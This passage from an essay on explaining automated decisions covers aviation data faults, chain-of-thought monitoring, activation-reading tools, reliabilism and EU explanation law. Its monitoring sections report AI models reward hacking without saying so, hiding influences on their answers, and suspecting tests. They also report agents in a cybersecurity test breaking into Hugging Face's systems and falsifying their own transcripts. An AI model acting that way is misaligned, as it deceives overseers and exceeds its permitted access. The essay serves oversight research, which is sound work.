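The flight computers normally used the average of the readings from the first two units. If either reading differed too much from the others, they ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. After that, they accepted whatever came next. A single false reading did no harm, and neither did most combinations. But on this flight, a second false reading was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began, so the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.1, got an angle of about 26 degrees and forced the nose down.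 This is known to have happened only once in over 28 million hours of flying by A330s and the related A340s.

The investigators explained the accident even though most of the angle readings were never recorded. The unit sent 16 readings a second, but the flight data recorder sampled only one of them, so the investigators couldn't tell how many false readings there had been or exactly when they came. But the recorder did capture a reading of 50.6 degrees just before each of the two times the nose dropped. Airbus's simulations then confirmed that such readings could produce the recorded movements.

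The false readings themselves were harder to explain. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, much as if the loan program had stored a debt under the name "income". But it couldn't establish what had started this. The unit should have saved fault messages in its permanent memory but saved none, apparently because the same failure had disrupted how it stored data. After someone switched the unit off and on again, it worked normally, but whatever state its processor had been in was lost.

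The investigators considered a software bug, corrupted software, damaged hardware, heat, vibration and radio interference, and found each unlikely. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. They were advised to test the affected units in a neutron beam, but the manufacturers didn't think it worthwhile. A successful test would have shown that a particle could cause the fault, but not that one did so on that flight.

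Replay would not have helped to identify a particle strike. It works only if the processor does the same thing each time it runs the same code on the same inputs, and a particle can change a stored value when no instruction does. Engineers would have needed a copy of the unit's memory from before it was switched off, and even that might have shown only the damage and not its cause.

Airbus redesigned its method for handling angle readings so that the same false readings should no longer push the nose down. Nobody knew what had triggered the fault in the unit, so its manufacturer could only make future units better at detecting such a fault.

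### Radiation and faulty processors

A similar question arose on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down while cruising between Cancún and Newark. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports the preliminary finding that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as one flight-control computer took over from another.

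On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the weakness affected one type of flight-control computer with a particular software version. In the worst case, it could cause a movement beyond what the aircraft's structure could bear. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. Airbus reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the work.

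Airbus's announcement described a weakness to radiation, which doesn't by itself show that a particle flipped a bit on the JetBlue flight. The powerful solar storm that autumn can't have been the cause, because SIDC's *Single event upset* dates it to 11 November, almost two weeks after the flight. But the airlines didn't need to fully explain what happened on the flight to remove the weakness. Like the balloon telescopes that Creel describes, aircraft can carry equipment that resists or corrects flipped bits.

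Processors on the ground also produce wrong results without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Facebook's engineers reported tracing missing files to one faulty processor core. That core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156. A program that used such results to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out. The same year, engineers at Google reported finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.

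Replay can miss a fault like Facebook's for a different reason. An engineer who reran the program on another machine would get the right answer and might decide that nothing had gone wrong. She would have to rerun it on the same core to see the fault. A useful record of a run in a large data centre therefore includes which processor carried it out, though even that may not be enough to reproduce the fault if the core fails only occasionally.

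### When a lost state prevents an explanation

People can sometimes work out a lost state from what survives. Suppose the bank knows that the applicant's debt was 35,000 before her repayment and 25,000 after it, but has no record of which figure the program read. If the program and the processor worked correctly, the refusal shows that the program read 35,000, because it would have approved her with a debt of 25,000.

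Suppose she had repaid only 2,000. Her margin would have been 15,000 before the repayment and 17,000 after it. The program would have refused her either way, so nobody could recover the margin from the decision. She could still learn why the bank refused her, since both figures are below 20,000. The missing margin would matter only to someone who wanted to know whether the repayment had arrived in time.

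A lost state prevents an explanation when the surviving evidence fits several possible sequences of events and the answer depends on which one occurred. On Qantas Flight 72, investigators could explain why the nose dropped because every sequence that fitted the evidence included false angle-of-attack readings at the wrong moments. But the evidence fitted several accounts of what had upset the processor, so they could not determine which was correct.

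In most ordinary software and in language models, losing internal states makes explanation harder but not impossible. Engineers can recompute the missing values if somebody kept the inputs, the exact software versions and, where rounding matters, details of the hardware and the batch. These records take up much less space than the states they can restore. Whether anyone keeps them depends less on space than on privacy, cost and the laws that require some companies to keep logs. Someone also has to decide before the run whether to keep them, when nobody knows which result will later need explaining.

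## Written reasoning as a record of what a model did

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, takes up about a millionth as much space as the activations that produced it, so a company can easily keep it. If the bank replaced its loan program with a language model, the model might write that the refused applicant's margin is 15,000, that this is below 20,000, and that it should refuse her. If the bank kept this text, it would have a record of the 15,000, which the old program overwrote.

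The text can also be part of the computation. A model produces each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can take without writing anything. Once it has written "15,000", it can use that number in its next step. If a problem needs enough steps, the model has to write down some of its intermediate results.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity for safety, because people can check the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It warns that such checks miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, describes using GPT-4o to check a reasoning model's chains of thought during training for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. GPT-4o did much better than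 a monitor that had only the model's actions and outputs.

### When written reasoning explains an answer

A chain of thought explains an answer only if it includes the reasoning that led to the answer and leaves out reasoning that had no effect on it. Suppose the bank's model refuses the applicant partly because of her birthplace but writes only about her margin. The text then omits one of the reasons for the refusal. Or suppose the model would have refused her whatever margin it had calculated. Its subtraction is correct but doesn't explain the refusal.

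An auditor can look for omissions in the written reasoning by changing only the birthplace in the application and running the model many times. If the decisions change but the reasoning never mentions birthplace, the reasoning is incomplete. To find out whether the calculation mattered, she can change the written margin to 25,000 and let the model continue from there. If it still refuses the application, it probably wasn't relying on the margin.

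### Testing for influences the text leaves out

A model can leave a decisive influence on its answer out of what it writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that promised a reward of 0.2 for an even number, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The result was sensitive to the exact prompt, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

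OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger set of tests. In some, researchers add a hint or make another controlled change, and a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer. In others, researchers use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a math problem that requires a particular theorem, and ask the second model which steps the first model took.

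The tests score the monitor on two rates, which can be combined by multiplying them:

score = share of real cases it flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the influenced answers and clears 90 per cent of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. A low score can mean that the text left something out or that the monitor misread it. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed some apparent differences between models by hand, they found that many came from the monitor's mistakes or from disagreements over how to grade a case.

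### Testing whether an answer needs the text

Researchers can also turn off the written reasoning. If a model still solves a problem without it, the text wasn't necessary, although it may have affected the result when it was there.

In another test, a model has to follow an instruction about its chain of thought while it solves a problem. OpenAI used more than 13,000 such tasks and reported results for the question-answering part. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the researchers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its chain of thought did not show how it had found the answer.

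These results measure what a model can do when asked. They make Astra's reasoning weaker evidence of what it did than the reasoning of a model that can't write irrelevant reasoning, but they don't show that Astra writes it unprompted. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had even more of this ability, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

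### Models that write less of their reasoning

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI found a similar change in GPT-6 Astra, and cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

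Astra seems to write less, though being able to work without writing doesn't mean a model will. OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Most of the drop came from chains of thought that were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones.

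The gap between the written reasoning and what influenced the answer remained in two sets of tests. In one, researchers asked health questions and varied the patient's stated opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed an influence that the answer sometimes disclosed.

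OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and inferred that hard tasks still leave a trace in its written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that monitorability fell but considers this reassurance unjustified. Failing to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than showing that a model can't produce it. Even if OpenAI is right, models can do a growing range of tasks without leaving a trace.

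OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. The increase happened during reinforcement learning, alongside a growing ability to work without text. The company is fairly confident that it wasn't directly grading the chain of thought to any significant extent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

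### A penalty on written reasoning

Grading a model's chain of thought can make it a worse record of what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng quotes.

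| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking had apparently risen by about a quarter, though someone who judged the model by its words would have thought it had fallen by more than half. Suppose the model had hacked 1,000 tasks at the start, 112 of them silently. If hacks rose by 26 per cent, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while the hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model presumably also used fewer incriminating words when it did mention a hack.

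In a comparable run in which Google no longer graded the reasoning, the model discussed hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a production model. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Designs that reason in activations

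Some researchers have built models that don't have to reason in words. An ordinary model uses its last layer's activations to score every possible token, picks one, and turns that token back into a list of numbers for the next step. In December 2024 researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the token and feeds the last layer's activations directly into the next step, then returns to words to answer. The researchers first trained it on written reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with steps that produce no words.

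Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on about 17 bits, while a list of 16,384 activations at 2 bytes each takes up 262,144 bits. Coconut can therefore carry forward several possible next steps at once instead of just one. It did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required planning, but worse on school mathematics problems.

Coconut's silent steps are transient states. They are harder to recover than an ordinary model's activations because they leave no words to feed back to the model. An engineer would have to either save the activations or rerun the whole series of silent steps and hope that small rounding differences didn't build up. Either way, she would still have to interpret lists of numbers.

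In late 2026 the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Mythos 5.2, still write their reasoning in words. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But every language model computes with activations between tokens, and Mythos 5.2 and Astra can evidently do more there than their predecessors could. Developers may therefore lose much of the written record even if they never adopt a design like Coconut.

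### Translating activations into text

If the reasoning isn't in the text, researchers can try to read it from the activations. *LatentQA* describes how to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, researchers might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, save its activations during the conversation that follows, and train a second model to identify that instruction from them. In December 2025 Anthropic published work on activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

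An oracle can guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple method and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a question on electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no question. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly. They train the first copy to write descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately, and measure success as

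1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation / squared error of guessing the average)

In the small loan network, the refused applicant's hidden units were 125 and 130. Suppose the averages over all applicants are 145 and 140. Guessing the averages gives a squared error of 20² + 10² = 500. If the second copy uses a description to guess 135 and 130, the squared error is 10² = 100 and the score is 1 − 100/500 = 0.8. Over many activations, the tools for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

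A description can score well and still contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific source that the text never mentioned. It was more reliable about general themes than details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but this difference was not consistent enough to check individual claims.

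These checks work for claims about the text a model has read, but claims about what it was thinking need other evidence. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Circuit tracing supported this, showing that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

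The researchers also checked whether the tool could detect when a model suspected it was being tested. The tool flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate, as expected if the tool was detecting real suspicion.

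But the tool also missed suspicions that the model had written down. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected suspicion less often than a reader of the text did. The researchers had sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, but the tool found no sign of suspicion even in tokens next to where the model had written it. Results can also depend on which layer the tool reads. When the team looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, a tool reading a layer near the middle revealed it, while one reading a later layer revealed only some of the resulting habits.

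These errors help explain why Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring but not yet as its main defence. An investigator can treat a description as a lead and look for other evidence, as the researchers did with the calculator, but a monitor deciding whether to stop a model may not have time. Nobody knows how often the descriptions are wrong about a model's thoughts, either.

### The Hugging Face investigation

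In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI for six days. They relied mainly on around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board the agents had used (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

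The written reasoning was still valuable. OpenAI said its system for monitoring chains of thought, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, though METR couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones. A stored chain of thought is therefore a reliable record only if the model that wrote it can't alter it afterwards.

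Henry argues that the main model seemed unreadable because nobody had read its activations. He accepts that this wasn't entirely a choice, since the tools for reading such long episodes are still at an early stage. The investigators couldn't have used them anyway, because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access either, so nobody could feed the transcripts back through the model to recompute its activations.

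## Whether reliability can replace explanation

People may know how often a system has been right even when nobody can reconstruct how it reached its answers. Patients take medicines on this basis, often without anyone knowing exactly how the medicines work. Humphreys wanted scientists to stop insisting on transparency for simulations, but said little about what else should justify the simulations' results.

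### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek proposed an answer they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to give a high proportion of true results.
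2. A computer system can be reliable even if nobody can survey its steps.
3. People can find out whether a system is reliable from indicators such as tests and the past success of its methods.
4. So people with good indicators of a system's reliability can justifiably believe its output without knowing how the system produced it.

The word "tends" matters because a single success doesn't show that a process is reliable. In Goldman's example, a bad espresso machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

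Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the indicators, whereas Goldman didn't require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. Each check may therefore need another check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the checking ends. But people who explain a result by reading the code face the same problem, since they have to trust the compiler.

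### Applying the indicators to a drug search

Durán and Formanek list four indicators of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the past successes and failures of the techniques used, and expert knowledge. Verification checks that a program solves its model's equations correctly, and validation checks the results against the real world. Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, though climate scientists have to rely on it more because they have little data for validation.

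In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types. His main example is a BenevolentAI system that searches for new uses for existing drugs. A team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for Covid-19 treatments, and it suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

| Type of indicator | Evidence for BenevolentAI's system |
|---|---|
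| Technical performance | Its search method had worked well on similar data |
| Scientific practice | It drew on published research and on known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs |
| Scrutiny by other scientists | Critics warned that baricitinib could harm patients with weak immune systems, Richardson's team largely agreed, and further laboratory tests supported the drug |

Durán thinks good technical performance is not enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Given one photograph from each group, it would pick out the criminal about 95 per cent of the time. Durán considers the network unreliable because it had no connection to what researchers know about crime.

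The BenevolentAI example is less conclusive than Durán suggests. It shows that Richardson's team had good reasons to test baricitinib. But one successful suggestion doesn't establish that the system tends to succeed, and Durán doesn't report how many of its other suggestions worked.

Establishing a tendency takes many cases. Suppose the bank tests a network on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent.

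### When conditions change

The bank's test shows how reliable the network is only for applicants like those in the test. If they all had salaries, the result is weak evidence of how the network will treat the self-employed. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement.

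Using a system can also change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically correct, presumably because hospitals gave those patients extra care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have lost the care that kept their risk low.

Durán replies that reliability is more than a past record, because a reliable system would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. He accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another, and that people should stop trusting it if it keeps failing.

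This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to know where the appropriate range ends. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that people who use an opaque weapon system may not know which mistakes it could make or why, so they can't restrict its use to avoid them. They think good human judgement can make up for some of this. More testing would help too, but testers have to think of the right conditions. A tester who realised that the network in Zednik's story recognised the weather instead of tanks would have known to try it on friendly tanks under cloudy skies.

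### When an artifact passes the tests

A system can also score well because of an artifact. If the people without convictions in Wu and Zhang's photographs smiled more often, a network that detected smiles would do well on those photographs and on new ones collected in the same way.

Wu and Zhang checked for one kind of artifact by retraining the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. But the pattern could have been smiles, since a smile detector would also fail once the labels were random.

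Durán and Formanek would use robustness analysis to look for artifacts. They describe a comparison of two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other simulated regions connected by travel. Their predicted peak times were close, which suggests that the timing was not an artifact of either model's design. The regional simulation produced more infections, by 5 to 10 per cent, and the researchers traced this to its assumption that everyone in a region mixes evenly.

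A comparison like this can't reveal an artifact that both models share, and these two started from the same initial conditions. Robustness analysis also requires some knowledge of how the models work, because once several models produce the same result, researchers are supposed to look for the common structure that produces it. They can't do that for neural networks whose workings they don't understand, so the method is most useful for systems that people can already partly explain.

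### What a bank owes a refused applicant

Suppose the bank's network is right about 99 per cent of applicants. An applicant could still be refused by mistake, perhaps because a clerk mistyped her debt, and knowing that the network is usually right won't help her find that out.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that people who govern others owe them explanations even if they decide well. Power over other people threatens their freedom and equality, so those who hold it must follow proper rules and have permission from the people they govern. But people can't enforce the rules or withdraw their permission if they can't tell how those in power are using it. Lazar thinks this applies to some technology companies as well as to governments, because those companies also make and enforce rules that people have to live by.

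One of his examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It averaged people's incomes over time. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in one half of the year and nothing in the other would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and so might seem to have claimed too much while out of work. Explaining this rule, which didn't require understanding a neural network, was enough to show that the government shouldn't have applied it.

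Robodebt was also inaccurate, so it doesn't show that people are entitled to explanations from those who use accurate systems. To argue that they are, Lazar compares such systems to a wise and kind dictator, whom people would still have reason to overthrow.

A reliabilist could reply that patients would rather have a treatment that works better than one their doctors can explain. Lazar agrees about medicine, but says it has three features often missing elsewhere. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. By contrast, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a system predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Banks likewise don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

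A better reply for the reliabilist is that the theory concerns what people may believe, not what they owe each other. A bank officer might be justified in believing that an applicant won't repay, and still have a duty to tell her why he refused her a loan. This makes reliabilism compatible with Lazar's argument, but then the bank can't fulfil that duty by showing that its network is accurate.

Lazar's argument may not entitle this applicant to a reason, though. He thinks the duty is owed mainly to the political community and that a general account of the system could satisfy it. The account would cover the rules and data the system uses, whether it treats similar people alike, and who approved it. The applicant has a more direct claim, because without a reason she can't correct a mistake or know what to change before she applies again.

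### What a proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can give people more confidence than a good record, because it also covers cases nobody has tried. But it may not explain any particular output. The small loan network refuses an applicant if hidden unit A is smaller than hidden unit B. Each additional 1,000 of income adds 2 to A and 1 to B, so a higher income can never turn an approval into a refusal. The bank can guarantee this to every applicant, but the guarantee doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

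A proof of a more complete property would tell her more. If the bank proved that the network refuses exactly those applicants whose margin is below 20,000, she could infer that her margin was too low, but she still wouldn't know how the network had computed this.

Proofs about real software used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

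The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these tests, that the program will always finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Running a fuzz test can check only some of those inputs.

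The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, so it doesn't cover hardware faults, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or x86 processors, which are much more widely used. The exclusion of x86 may be temporary. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported the first published proof that covers an x86 Linux program from start to finish.

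A more basic limit is that a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs that break unstated rules for how software should behave rarely cause the failures automated tools look for. If someone wrote 2,000 instead of 20,000 in the loan program, one could still prove that it never crashes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part is increasingly stating what the software should do and modeling it correctly.

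Nobody is likely to read the proofs either, since they average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 tests. People instead rely on a proof checker, so their confidence in the proofs depends on the checker's reliability, much as Durán and Formanek would expect.

Gavran (2026) says in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that interest in verification has grown partly because people who write programs with AI agents understand those programs less well. A proof can make such a program safer to use without helping anyone understand it.

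### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people expect more transparency from machines than from each other. For example, people don't expect a loan officer to explain what his brain was doing when he made a decision. Yet he may be swayed in the first few seconds by how well dressed an applicant is, without noticing, and may later make up a more respectable reason.

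Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises the argument in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

Zerilli and colleagues are less opposed to transparency than this summary suggests. They support some kind of right to an explanation and mainly disagree with others about its form. They think explanations of automated decisions should be short and focus on the main reasons, like everyday explanations of what people do. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she is saving to buy a house, that reason is more useful than a description of her neurons. They criticise a House of Lords committee for proposing to delay AI systems that can't fully explain decisions with a substantial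 effect on someone's life, since people can't fully explain their decisions either.

They are right that most applicants would find "Your debts are too high for your income" more useful than a list of weights. But that reason is useful only if it is true, and someone may have to look inside the network or experiment on it to find out. False reasons aren't acceptable just because loan officers also give them. Lazar adds that institutions can explain human decisions by showing what evidence people used and what procedures they followed, without knowing anyone's private thoughts.

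Machines also differ from people in scale. One loan officer's prejudices affect only the applicants he sees, but a single model can be used to assess millions. A mistake in the model can therefore do far more harm, and investigating it can help far more people.

People who use the same model also share its mistakes. Suppose loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 1 in 20 good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 1 in 8,000. If all three banks instead use one model with the same error rate, and the applicant gives each bank the same information, the chance is 1 in 20. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the difference would be smaller, but they are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes.

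Machines are also easier to inspect than people. Nobody can make a loan officer forget an application and judge it again with the applicant's birthplace changed, or switch off part of his brain to see whether his decision changes. Engineers with access to a network can do both. The first premise may therefore be true, but it doesn't support the second, because people can reasonably ask for more transparency where more is available. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency in some situations.

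### When reliability is enough

Whether people need an explanation depends on what they want to do with the system's output.

| Purpose | Is reliability enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting something under familiar conditions | Usually | People can compare past predictions with what happened |
| Repairing a system | Rarely | An error rate shows that something is wrong, but not where |
| Contesting a decision | No | The applicant has to know that the bank recorded her debt as 35,000 instead of 3,500 |
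| Understanding something scientifically | No | A correct prediction doesn't show what causes the result |

Engineers can sometimes fix a fault without explaining it, for example by retraining a network on more varied photographs and testing it again. But if they don't know the cause, they may not know which photographs to add or whether the fault will come back.

The baricitinib case shows why scientists need explanations too. Critics knew that the drug blocks signals that help the body fight viruses, so they realised it could be dangerous for some patients. They were relying on an explanation of how the drug works, not of how BenevolentAI's system had found it. Researchers might use a reliable system to choose which drug to test without anyone understanding the system, but doctors still need to know how the drug works to predict whom it might harm.

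## What laws require to be explained and recorded

In the European Union and the United States, a refused loan applicant has a legal right to a reason, even if the bank's system is right about nearly everyone else. Other laws require companies to keep records of how their systems operate, whether or not anyone has complained. A company can meet either duty without meeting the other. For example, a bank might give the applicant a clear reason but keep no records that would let anyone check it.

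### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the person has a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result.

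The case began when a phone company refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a mobile contract that cost 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. It argued that the rest was a trade secret.

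A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should have told CK. The expert said it should have given her the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. It should also have listed scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that CK was entitled to a short, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling CK to what extent different data would have changed the result might be enough.

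The bank could easily do this for its loan program. It could tell the applicant that it had subtracted her debts from her income, and that it would have approved her if she had owed 30,000 or less.

If the bank used a neural network, it could find the same figure by running the network on altered applications, without knowing how the network worked inside. But a true statement about her debts might leave out another cause. For example, the network might also have approved her if she had been born elsewhere. The bank has to make clear which of her personal data it used, so it would have to include her birthplace. If the network had instead picked up the same pattern from her postcode, the bank could truthfully list the postcode without knowing that it was standing in for her birthplace.

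The GDPR doesn't specify how long a company must keep what it needs to give such an explanation. To answer the applicant a year later, the bank would need her original data and the version of the network that assessed her. A newer version might approve her with debts of 32,000, but that wouldn't explain the original decision.

### When a person makes the final decision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a right to an explanation to some people whose cases the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

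Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right applies even when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads the network's score, looks at the application and refuses it, the bank would have to explain what the score contributed and what else the officer considered, but it wouldn't have to describe the network's activations. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused automatically by the network would normally rely on the GDPR.

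The bank's hand-written program probably falls outside the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. The GDPR does not distinguish between these two kinds of system.

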